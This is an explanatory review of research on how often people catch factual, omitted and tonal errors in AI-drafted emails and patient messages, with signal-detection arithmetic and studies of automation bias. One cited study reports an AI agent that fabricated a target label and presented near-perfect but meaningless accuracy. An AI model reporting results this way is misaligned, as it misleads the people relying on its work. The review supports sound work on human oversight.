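# Whether people catch factual and tonal errors in AI-drafted text they review

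## What a reviewer of an AI draft has to do, and how missed errors are counted

In draft review, a person reads text that an AI system has written in their name, then sends, edits or discards it. Email programs, office software and hospital messaging systems all offer such drafts. Much of the research comes from medicine. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on drafting replies to patients with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages, and the live trials ran mainly in the inbox of Epic, an electronic health record system.

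A reviewer's job is to catch mistakes in the AI's draft. How often reviewers catch them depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and on what they would have to look at to notice it.

### One reply with three faults

Take an invented case. Helen manages a building of rented workshops. On Monday 5 October one of her tenants, Martin, writes that he can't make Thursday's boiler inspection. He asks her to move it to the following week, and he asks whether his sister may let the engineer in if he is away. Helen books a new slot, and her email assistant drafts this:

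> Hi Martin,
>
> No problem at all! The boiler inspection is now on Wednesday 14 October at 10 am. Great to get this one ticked off soon. Have a fantastic week!
>
> Helen

The draft's spelling and grammar are fine, but it has three other errors. It gives the wrong date for the engineer's visit, which is on Thursday the 15th, and Helen can only learn that from her calendar. This is a factual error, a statement that is false or contradicts what the sender knows. The draft also doesn't answer Martin's question about his sister, which Helen will notice if she rereads his message or remembers the question. This is an omission, something the message needed to say and does not. Finally, the draft tells Martin to "Have a fantastic week!" when his father died on Friday. He told Helen on the phone, so a stranger reading the email thread would find the line harmless. This is a tonal error, in which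 the warmth, formality or stance is wrong for the recipient or the occasion, even if the facts are right. To catch it, Helen needs to know Martin's situation and have it in mind as she reads.

Proofreading would have found none of the three, because it means looking for faults visible in the text itself, such as "Wendesday", or a message with the 14th in one line and the 15th in the next. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, planted faults of this sort in passages for readers aged about 20 and about 71. They included misspellings ("graeter danger"), errors of grammar (snow that "plaster itself on the mountain") and errors of meaning (icy masses that move down a mountain because the snow is "never building up"). Finding the errors of meaning takes some thought, but readers need no information from outside the passage.

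Readers can also miss an error when the evidence for it is on the page. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, a 1992 experiment, people read short paragraphs containing two contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradiction. When they later had to recall the paragraph, those who had missed it often remembered only one of the statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. The proposed explanation is that they believed too strongly in the overall picture they had already formed, or in their prior beliefs.

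Source checking means comparing a statement with something outside the text, such as a calendar, a price list or a patient's record. "Wednesday 14 October" is a plausible date that fits the rest of the message, so Helen could not find the error by rereading. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent to predict which employees would leave a company, from a dataset that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent invented a "left the company" label from certain columns, then trained a model to predict that label from the same columns. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more is meaningless, because the model is only recovering the rule the agent used to make the label. The reported results look normal, so a reader has to check how the label was made to find the flaw. Of the 15 submitted notebooks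 that presented a trained model, 11 contained it. The participants were steering the agent as well as reviewing its work, under a 30-minute limit, so this figure is not a rate for draft review, but the flaw is the same kind of error as Helen's wrong date.

Omissions need a third procedure because they leave no wrong phrase in the draft for a reviewer to notice. Helen could check every statement in the draft against her calendar, correct the date, and still send a message that leaves Martin wondering about his sister. To find an omission, she has to start from Martin's message instead of the draft, list what he asked, and look for each answer in the draft.

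AI reviewers seem to have the same trouble. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems or settings. The best caught 71, and all eleven together caught 93. The seven errors that none of them caught were all deletions, including the removal of a statement that the paper had reported all its measures and exclusions. These reviewers were machines and had only the altered paper, whereas Helen can compare the draft with Martin's email, so the results are only a hint about human reviewers.

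### Why counting edits is not enough

Suppose Helen's firm wants to know how well its staff review drafts. It can easily record what they change. According to the scoping review, studies of drafted patient messages commonly do this, using measures such as message length and edit distance, which is the number of small changes needed to turn the draft into the sent message.

Edit distance cannot give a detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that reviewers notice or correct. If Helen changes "Hi" to "Dear", cuts the exclamation marks and rewrites the last line, the edit distance is large, but the message still gives Martin the wrong day. Changing "Wednesday 14" to "Thursday 15" would fix this, the worst fault in the message, with only a small edit distance. Sorting edits into real corrections and matters of taste would help, but calculating the rate also requires the number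 of errors originally in the drafts, which nobody knows.

Surveys also leave out the errors that reviewers miss. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners about software that writes up their consultations. Among 141 current users, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. A doctor who reports errors in one note out of ten may have good software or may be missing half of the errors, and would give the same answer in either case.

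To measure how many errors reviewers miss, experimenters plant known mistakes in some drafts, leave the others correct, and give them all to reviewers. A planted error that a reviewer leaves uncorrected counts as a miss. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors, and checked whether each error was gone when the physician "sent" the reply. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar design for AI-assisted writing. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a plan and a draft for each task, told it which type of error to introduce where they wanted one, and inspected the output by hand. They showed all participants the same texts, whereas a live model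 would have given each person different mistakes to find.

A detection rate from planted errors depends on the errors as much as on the reviewers. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. He says he does not know whether his errors resemble those in real papers or occur in similar proportions. The same doubt applies to errors planted in emails. If most of them are wrong dates, the detection rate will mostly measure how well reviewers catch wrong dates.

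### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

Catching errors is easy for a reviewer who objects to everything. A good measure therefore has to count false alarms too, meaning correct text that a reviewer marks or changes as wrong. The standard arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study whether people could hear a faint tone, and which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for practical use. It starts from two proportions:

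- H, the detection rate: drafts with an error that the reviewer catches, divided by all drafts with an error. The miss rate is 1 − H.
- F, the false-alarm rate: correct drafts that the reviewer marks as wrong, divided by all correct drafts.

The theory supposes that every draft arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some faulty drafts look innocent and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain level, the criterion. Two separate things then determine H: how far apart the two groups lie, and where the reviewer has set the criterion. The formulas pull them apart:

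d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two groups, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell faulty drafts from correct ones. The criterion, c, is positive for a reviewer inclined to let drafts pass and negative for one inclined to object.

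Say Joan and Peter each review 100 drafts, of which 20 contain an error. Each catches 14 of those 20. Joan also objects to 8 of the 80 correct drafts, and Peter to 32.

| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Peter | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 + 0.25 = 0.78 | −0.14 |

(The calculations use unrounded values.) A study that reported only H would show Peter and Joan as equal. But Peter gets his 70% largely by being suspicious of everything, which is hard to keep up when more than two thirds of his objections are groundless. If he objected to correct drafts as rarely as Joan does, and his ability to tell good drafts from bad stayed the same, his z(H) would be 0.78 − 1.28 = −0.50. This gives an H of about 0.31, or 6 errors caught out of 20.

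The difference between sensitivity and criterion matters when choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. Training could also change either one. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course in recognising AI-generated images. The course had shown the analysts 50 fakes and only 7 real pictures, so it might simply have taught them to call more images fake. Their sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36, while their criterion (c) moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12 towards calling images fake, so most of the gain looks like real skill.

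d' is unaffected by a reviewer's general tendency to flag errors only if both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. z is also infinite when a rate is 0 or 1, which happens often when each reviewer sees only a handful of planted errors. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of drafts of each kind, so four catches out of four count as 4.5/5, or 0.90.

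The bigger problem is that F is often missing. Litvak could not measure it because the original papers already had flaws, and nobody had checked which of the extra complaints were justified. He found that the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments overall. One caught 66 planted errors with 704 comments and another caught 52 with 227, but without F we can't tell which is the better reviewer.

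### What reaches the recipient

For the person at the other end, only the errors that get through count:

share of messages sent with an error = share of drafts with an error × miss rate

If 20% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of those, 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of messages are sent with an error. The share of drafts with errors has to be measured in real use, because in an experiment the experimenters choose it. The physicians, for example, were given eighteen drafts, four of which had errors.

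A better drafting system proportionally reduces the errors that get sent only if H, the share of errors reviewers catch, stays the same. If errors fall from 20% to 10% of drafts but H falls from 0.70 to 0.40, 6% of messages still go out wrong, as before. Two experiments give reason to worry that H could fall. One, with 903 office workers, gives evidence that people catch fewer errors in polished text. The other, with 2,784 reviewers, bears on what happens when early output is accurate and errors are rare.

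The formula treats each faulty draft as having one error, but Helen's has three. If she had a 70% chance of catching each, independently of the others, she would catch all three only 34% of the time. The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, such as when they mistake a correct date for an error and change it.

### Reviewers who know there is something to find

Helen isn't usually told that four of her next eighteen drafts are wrong. Participants in experiments are sometimes told something similar, and it changes how they read. The clearest demonstration involves phishing, which is fraudulent email that poses as legitimate. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails in a role play, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about spotting phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

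The warning made people better at telling phishing from real email, without making them lean towards calling everything phishing. Because forewarning raises d' itself, calculating d' does not correct for its effect. The effect may differ in size for a draft from one's own assistant, since these were incoming emails from possible crooks. But its direction is very probably the same, so a detection rate from people who knew that errors were present is best read as higher than the same people would achieve in ordinary work.

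### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors they would otherwise have found. It covers following a machine's wrong advice and overlooking a problem the machine failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from settings such as aviation.

The words "would otherwise have found" make automation bias harder to demonstrate than a miss. If Helen overlooks the wrong date, she might also have overlooked it in a draft from a human colleague. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists and their software, describes a strict measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, the number of cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong judgment. This is seldom possible to measure with email, because Helen doesn't write her own version before seeing the draft.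 An experimenter would have to give other reviewers the same faulty text as a colleague's work, or have them write the reply from scratch, and compare the results. Without such a comparison, a count of misses can't show how many happened because a machine wrote the draft.

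## An email experiment: 126 people answer messages on their phones with AI drafts

*Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Bayreuth in Germany, is the nearest thing to such a comparison for ordinary email. In the study, 126 people answered emails on their own phones, each typing some replies unaided and producing others with AI help. The researchers were testing a new design for email apps, not how well people review drafts. But they gave participants facts to take into account, kept those facts from the AI, and then checked which replies reflected them. The unaided replies show how often people leave out a fact when they write without an AI draft.

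### Nine emails, each with a briefing

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, at about £10 an hour. The participants were 18 to 72 years old, nearly all were native English speakers, and about 70% answered emails every day. Each answered nine emails on topics such as a school reunion, a sales offer, a colleague's access to a server and a retirement present. The emails had a median length of 57 words.

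Each participant answered three of the nine emails by typing into a reply box. For another three, the AI generated a full reply. Participants could first type an instruction ("sorry, away that weekend", say) or leave the box empty, then accept the result as an editable draft or ask for a new one. Gmail and Outlook worked in much the same way at the time. The remaining three emails used the researchers' own design, in which people reply sentence by sentence. Tapping a sentence in the incoming email opened a box with six suggested answers to it, two positive, two negative and two neutral, and people could also type their own. On the next screen, they could press a button to have the AI turn their answers into a finished email, or write a whole reply if they had none. The researchers rotated the emails and the order of the interfaces so that no interface got all the easy emails or was always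 used first.

Before each email, participants read a briefing on what the reply should take into account. For the reunion email, they read that they were unavailable on a certain date. They could reopen the briefing at any time. The AI, Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, received only the incoming email and whatever the participant typed or selected.

The researchers added the briefings because of a trial run with 17 people. Nearly 80% of the suggestions those people accepted had been generated without them typing anything to guide the AI. The researchers suspected that some participants were accepting any text that would finish the task. To check, they needed to know what each reply should contain.

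### How a briefing resembles a planted omission

Zindulka and colleagues compare reading a briefing to checking a calendar app, so the briefing plays the same role as Helen's calendar. An AI that cannot see the calendar can get the date right only by luck or if the user supplies it. The researchers therefore knew of a fact that each reply needed and the AI lacked, much as if they had deleted it from a finished draft. Two of them independently marked whether each reply contained the key information, and the team settled the doubtful cases.

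People in this experiment could prevent an error by typing the fact into their instruction before the AI wrote the draft, whereas a planted error would be in the draft whatever they typed. The researchers don't report how many drafts lacked the fact when they first appeared, so their results give the share of replies sent without it but not the share of omissions that people caught.

A reply could fail the check by contradicting the briefing as well as by leaving something out. For example, it would fail if it said you'll be at the reunion when the briefing says you are away that day. Some AI drafts apparently did contradict the briefing. One participant complained that the AI "seemed to resist wanting to offer access to my colleague".

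Other faults could go uncounted. If Martin's email had been one of the nine, a reply that ignored his question about his sister would have counted as fine unless the briefing mentioned her. The researchers also didn't count false alarms.

In one respect, the design is closer to ordinary work than many planted-error experiments. Participants were told to consider the briefing when answering, which is much milder than telling them that some drafts are wrong.

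### Seventeen seconds on the editing screen

With full generation, people accepted the first draft 72% of the time. They sent 78% of the emails unedited, and when they did edit, they typed about twelve words. On average, they spent 17 seconds on the screen where they could edit the draft.

Those 17 seconds don't capture all the time people could spend reviewing, because they could already read the draft on the previous screen, before accepting it. They spent 1.31 minutes there typing instructions, waiting for the AI and reading the result, but the logs don't record the time for each separately. An unedited draft may also have been reviewed properly, for example by someone who typed "away that weekend" and saw it in the reply before pressing send.

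People edited just as rarely in the sentence-by-sentence interface, leaving 92% of the suggestions they accepted unchanged. When they had the AI improve the whole email and accepted the result, they sent it unchanged 84% of the time.

Full generation was quicker than typing by 70 seconds per email, a statistically significant difference. The sentence-by-sentence interface was not significantly quicker than typing.

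| Interface | Average time per email | Spelling and grammar errors per 1,000 characters | Replies that missed a key briefing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by hand | 3.20 min | 3.75 | 13% |
| Full generation | 2.03 min | 1.76 | 18% |
| Sentence by sentence | 2.95 min | 1.82 | 23% |

### Which differences were significant

People missed the briefing point significantly more often with the sentence-by-sentence interface than with full generation or typing by hand (p = 0.040 in both cases). The latter two did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.857). A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

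The value of 0.857 is surprisingly high for a gap of five percentage points with 378 replies on each side. It is that high because the statistical model had a separate term for replies that the AI generated without any input from the user. The test therefore compares typing with full generation after setting aside the extra misses in those replies, which leaves an estimated difference close to zero. So when people told the AI what to say, their replies did not clearly miss the point more often than typed replies. The estimate is quite uncertain, though. If 13% of typed replies miss the point, the confidence interval for full generation runs from roughly 9% to 20%.

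A firm deciding whether to give its staff a draft button needs the plain totals, because some of the staff will press it without typing anything. Those totals are about 68 misses in 378 replies against about 49. Zindulka and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. A rough calculation that treats every reply as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, but the published percentages are rounded, so the true figure could fall on either side of 0.05. The extra misses are quite likely real, but this experiment can't establish that.

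If these differences are real, writing 100 emails with full generation saves just under two hours but adds about five missed points, or one for every 23 minutes saved. That is worthwhile if a missed point only leads to one more email to sort it out, but not if it sends an engineer to a locked building. Over the same number of emails, the sentence-by-sentence interface adds ten missed points and saves only 25 minutes, and even that saving may be due to chance.

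The sentence-by-sentence interface did worst, which is a little odd because it was the one that kept the incoming email in view. The researchers suggest that people given a single generated text paid more attention to it, and that suggestions which load automatically are tempting to accept. There may also be a simpler reason. Seeing the email helps people answer its questions, as participants in the trial run generally agreed, but it doesn't remind them of a date that appears only in the briefing.

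### The 83 replies generated without any input

In 83 cases, people gave the AI no input. They either left the instruction box empty or skipped the sentence-by-sentence step and had the AI write the whole reply. Of these replies, 49% missed a key point of the briefing. Zindulka and colleagues think people who wanted to be fast accepted the AI's text without checking it closely.

That may well have happened, but 49% is not the rate at which people overlook faults in drafts. The AI had no access to the briefing, and the researchers' prompt for full replies told it to make nothing up beyond the user's instruction. Yet about half of the replies contained the right information. In some of them the AI presumably guessed right, which is easy enough if the briefing says to accept an invitation. In others the participant must have added the fact afterwards. How the replies divide between these two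 explanations makes a great deal of difference:

- If the AI guessed right in all 42 of the good replies, only 41 drafts were faulty and people sent every one of them. The miss rate would be 100%.
- If the AI never guessed right, all 83 drafts were faulty and people repaired 42 of them. The miss rate would be 49%.

The true rate for these replies lies somewhere between the two.

The no-input group also excludes some of the people who reviewed well. With full generation, participants began about 68 emails without an instruction, and in about 35 of those they rejected the first draft and asked for another. Some then typed an instruction, which took their reply out of the group. The 49% therefore leaves out anyone who noticed that the draft lacked the date and fixed it this way. Some of the rejections may have been about style rather than content. Still, people rejected only 23% of the first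 drafts for which they had typed an instruction, so they evidently saw that something was wrong with many of the drafts written without one.

Participants chose whether to type an instruction, and someone who clicked past the briefing would have had nothing to type. That person would probably have left the fact out of a handwritten reply too. In that case, ignoring the briefing caused both the missing instruction and the poor reply, and the draft did no harm.

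The statistical model addresses part of this objection. It gives each participant a baseline, so someone who missed the point in all nine replies, including typed ones, could not alone produce the gap. It also gives each incoming email a baseline, in case people left the box empty mainly for the harder ones. With both adjustments, the odds that a reply covered the point were still less than a fifth as high when the user had given no input. But a personal baseline can't account for someone who reads six briefings carefully and skips three because the session is dragging on. To rule out that explanation, the researchers would have to randomly assign some people to start from a draft made without input and others to type an instruction first.

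The 83 no-input replies account for only some of the misses with AI help. Without them, about 17% of the remaining 673 replies from the two AI interfaces missed the point, compared with 13% of the typed replies. Given the results for each interface, most of that remaining gap probably comes from the sentence-by-sentence design.

### Cleaner text with more facts missing

Both AI interfaces roughly halved the number of spelling and grammar errors per character, a statistically significant improvement. The number of errors per email fell less, from about 1.1 in typed replies to 0.9 in fully generated ones, because the generated replies were longer, averaging 536 characters compared with 303. Every fully generated reply had a greeting and all but one had a closing line, whereas 14% of typed replies had no closing line.

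These faults, which a reader can see in the text itself, became rarer, while faults that only someone who knows the briefing could spot became, if anything, more common. A recipient would have had trouble noticing the второй kind. The researchers read all the replies and found that most of those that didn't follow the briefing would still have been believable. For example, an organiser who receives a polite, well-spelt message accepting the invitation has no reason to doubt it.

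The participants' opinions don't reveal the problem either. After each email, they rated whether the app had helped them write a good reply, and both AI interfaces scored far above plain typing. Only five of the 126 preferred to work without AI, although participants felt somewhat less in control of the content with AI help.

### Paid participants and no consequences

Zindulka and colleagues point out that people in a paid online study probably want to finish quickly, and that sending a poor reply had no consequences for them. Participants may therefore have accepted drafts more readily than they would at work. The researchers add that people also answer real emails in a hurry, and that many participants left thoughtful comments, which suggests they were not just clicking through.

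People's accounts of their own habits support the worry about consequences. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users of language models in the German-speaking world, participants reported that they often verified output that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions and minor tasks without checking. If these self-reports are accurate, the Bayreuth figures are probably too pessimistic for a reply to an important client, though they may be close for the routine messages that fill most inboxes.

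The 13% miss rate for typed replies shows how artificial the task was. People who were really unavailable on the day of a reunion would surely not forget to mention it in one reply out of eight. Participants forgot because the fact was not about their own lives and they had read it only a minute or two before. This raises the miss rates for all three interfaces, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Even the differences could be inflated, though, because a bored participant who has to type the reply anyway might as well type the right answer, while one with a finished draft can just send it.

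A current assistant with access to the user's calendar would often have the missing date, so fewer of its drafts would need correcting. An experiment with an AI that lacked such information can't show whether people would notice the remaining faulty drafts.

### Other experiments with drafted email

*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in Japan in which AI help improved the content of replies. Twelve people answered emails in three ways: without AI, with drafts they requested by typing a prompt, and with a system that first read the incoming email and asked them questions about it. Given Martin's email, such a system might ask Helen whether his sister may let the engineer in, then write the reply from her answer. Eighteen other people rated the replies on a seven-point scale. The average rating for how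 well a reply dealt with what the sender had asked was 5.19 without AI, 5.68 with prompted drafts and 5.88 with the questions.

The sample is tiny, and the significant result was for overall quality, where the question system beat writing without AI. The direction is still plausible, and it fits the Bayreuth results, because an AI that reads the incoming email can find the requests in it and prompt the user to address them, but the briefing points were facts that only the user had. The Japanese raters were judging whether a reply met the sender's demands, so a confident answer with the wrong date could have scored well.

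One participant said that with prompted drafts "I might have overlooked the recipient's requests", but that the questions gave them confidence. Another said they barely thought about the other person when using the question system, because replying only meant selecting options. A system that lists the sender's requests may therefore help users avoid leaving questions unanswered, but give them less reason to think about what else the reply should say.

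Neither experiment planted errors in finished drafts, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so with ordinary email, although research on customer service or government correspondence might contain one. The Bayreuth design would need only a small change. Researchers could give the AI the briefing, alter one fact in some of the drafts, and count how many people correct it. For now, researchers who want a human detection rate have to use one from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests AI systems as checkers of clinical notes, takes its human comparison for omissions from the physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients.

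Researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, have registered a trial that may help show how well people catch errors in office documents. In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, HR and finance professionals review documents that contain planted errors. The researchers first introduce an assistant to them as an AI tool, a human employee or an AI employee, then compare how many errors each group finds. The registration gives dates in January 2026 and lists the trial as still in development.

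## Twenty physicians review drafted replies to patients

There is not yet an experiment on email, so this section uses a simulation with primary care physicians, which Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers came from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, and they recruited 20 practising physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors.

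### The four faulty drafts

Medical Economics lists the errors:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

A physician can find the typo by proofreading, but has to know the current vaccination guidance or look it up to catch the vaccination error. The other two errors, involving the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, are omissions. A generic reply about stomach viruses looks fine until the physician rereads the patient's message and thinks about the symptoms, much as Helen has to reread Martin's email to find the question about his sister. None of the four errors was tonal.

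The published accounts don't specify whether the researchers planted the errors or picked drafts that already contained them. The researchers probably planted at least the misspelled drug name, since language models rarely make that mistake. Either way, they knew which errors the drafts contained. The accounts also don't mention whether anyone warned the physicians to expect errors. If someone did, the physicians probably caught more than they would have in ordinary work.

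### Thirteen to fifteen misses per draft

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the range as 13 to 15, and the ketoacidosis reply was at the top of it, since only five physicians flagged the problem. The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project, or between two and three of the four. (The counts per draft imply at least 67.5%, so the published figures don't quite agree, but the difference is trivial.)

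Only one physician dealt with all four errors. This person may have been an unusually good reviewer, but could also have been lucky. If every physician had a one in three chance of catching each error, independently of the others, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 caught all four.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, several must have edited each draft but left the error in. These cases made up between 37% and 48% of the misses across all four drafts. A clinic that treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would overlook all of these misses.

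The physicians may have noticed more of the errors than they corrected. epocrates describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed", which suggests that a partial correction counted as a miss. For example, a physician who added "call us if he gets worse" to the stomach-bug reply would have had some doubt about it, but the child would still need urgent care.

None of the accounts reports a false-alarm rate for the other 14 drafts, so the physicians who caught the errors may have been discerning or may just have rewritten a lot.

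### How precise a result from 20 people can be

Take a draft that 13 of the 20 physicians missed. The miss rate in the sample, p, is 0.65, and the usual rough formula for a 95% confidence interval with n people is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/20) = 0.65 ± 0.21

This gives 44% to 86%, but the formula is unreliable for samples this small. The Wilson interval, a common replacement that pulls the estimate towards 50%, gives 43% to 82%. If these 20 people were a random sample of similar physicians, that would be the plausible range for the share of all such physicians who would miss this draft.

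That estimate is very imprecise, but even at the low end, the final check fails 43% of the time, which is too unreliable when the draft overlooks a blood clot.

The same calculation for the ketoacidosis reply, with 15 misses, gives 53% to 89%. The two intervals overlap so much that the study can't show whether physicians miss some kinds of error more often than others. A difference of two misses, for example, isn't enough to conclude that omissions are harder to catch than typos.

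Across the four drafts, the physicians missed the error in 54 of 80 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the interval for the miss rate would be 57% to 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because the decisions came from only 20 people, and a physician who skims one draft probably skims others. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of errors. Another set of four might have been much easier or harder to catch, and we can't estimate by how much from these data.

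### Eighteen of the twenty trusted the drafts

After the task, the physicians rated the drafts. The PcMED Project gives these results:

| Description of the drafts | Share who agreed | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% | 19 |
| Trustworthy | 90% | 18 |
| Reduced cognitive workload | 80% | 16 |
| Empathetic | 75% | 15 |
| Safe to use | 75% | 15 |
| Accurate | 70% | 14 |

Nineteen of the 20 physicians had sent at least one reply with an error in it, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one.

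Some of the favourable ratings are reasonable. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no significant error, and a draft can save a physician work even if it needs correcting. Calling the drafts safe is harder to defend, because two of the 18 overlooked a possible emergency.

The simplest explanation is that people can't mark a draft down for an error they haven't seen. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a paper on how people judge an AI system's written reasoning, describes the same failure, where someone trusts the reasoning "because its error went unnoticed". If Helen's firm asked its staff to rate the accuracy of their email drafts, the people who missed the most errors might well give the highest ratings.

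The ratings can't show that trust caused the physicians to miss errors. They gave the ratings after reviewing the drafts, so missing the errors could have led them to trust the drafts instead. Comparing the physicians who trusted the drafts with those who didn't wouldn't help, because only two didn't. At least four physicians called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate, so the word evidently meant something looser to them than "free of errors". To find out whether trust makes reviewers miss more errors, researchers would have to raise or lower it in randomly chosen groups and count the errors each group missed.

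Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did something similar with advice rather than drafts. In one experiment, students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and many of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, with every student, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of.

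Students who were shown the correct answer after each conversation learned which assistant to believe. On the fifth question, 67% of them gave in to the assistant that had been right before, compared with 21% for the one that had been wrong. Among students who weren't shown the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. These students still rated the two assistants differently on how deceptive they seemed.

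Like the students without feedback, people who review email usually don't learn whether they missed an error. Helen finds out that she sent the wrong date only if Martin turns up on the wrong day or writes back to ask.

### Would the physicians have made the same mistakes alone?

A physician who doesn't know that the vaccination guidance has changed would also give the old advice in a reply written without AI. The two-thirds miss rate therefore combines errors that physicians would have caught in other circumstances with errors they didn't know enough to catch. Separating the two would require a comparison group, and the published accounts mention none. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the ketoacidosis reply, since Medical Economics says the child had textbook signs.

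Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then let them change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. This made it possible to tell whether a physician got a question wrong from lack of knowledge or by deferring to the AI. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

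The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. In 61 of those 92 (66%), the physician's final answer was also wrong, which is almost the same as the average miss rate in Biro's simulation. But in 44 of the 61, the physician had already answered wrongly before seeing the AI's answer. Only the other 17, in which the physician gave up a correct answer, are cases of automation bias in the strict sense.

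The proportions could be quite different for drafted replies. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first, which may have made them more willing to defend it, while someone who opens a finished draft may never form their own view. The physicians also abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that one of the AI's cited sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support.

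In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half were offered unmodified advice, and half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, even though all the participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. This comparison measures how flawed advice affects diagnosis rather than how often physicians catch errors in text they review.

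The trial's abstract attributes the drop to automation bias. Physicians clearly scored lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but so would a physician who had no idea of the diagnosis and followed the advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so the result can't show how many of the errors the physicians would have avoided on their own.

Human drafts have errors too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians read summaries that AI or other clinicians had written from simulated patient records, and reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the human ones. The study doesn't report what share of the errors they caught, but it shows that researchers can have the same reviewers check both kinds of text.

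Such a comparison would have to separate the effect of the text from the effect of believing that a machine wrote it. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants weren't told whether their adviser was a person or an AI. The AI persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but the AI's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were dealing with an AI, and this belief made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded. If the same holds for drafts, telling reviewers that a colleague wrote the text may not make them more careful.

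### Why the physicians may have missed so much

Doctors can do much better when finding errors is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. These errors may have been easier to catch than the four in Biro's drafts, so the gap can't all be attributed to the task, but it is large enough that doctors can probably do better than Biro's physicians did.

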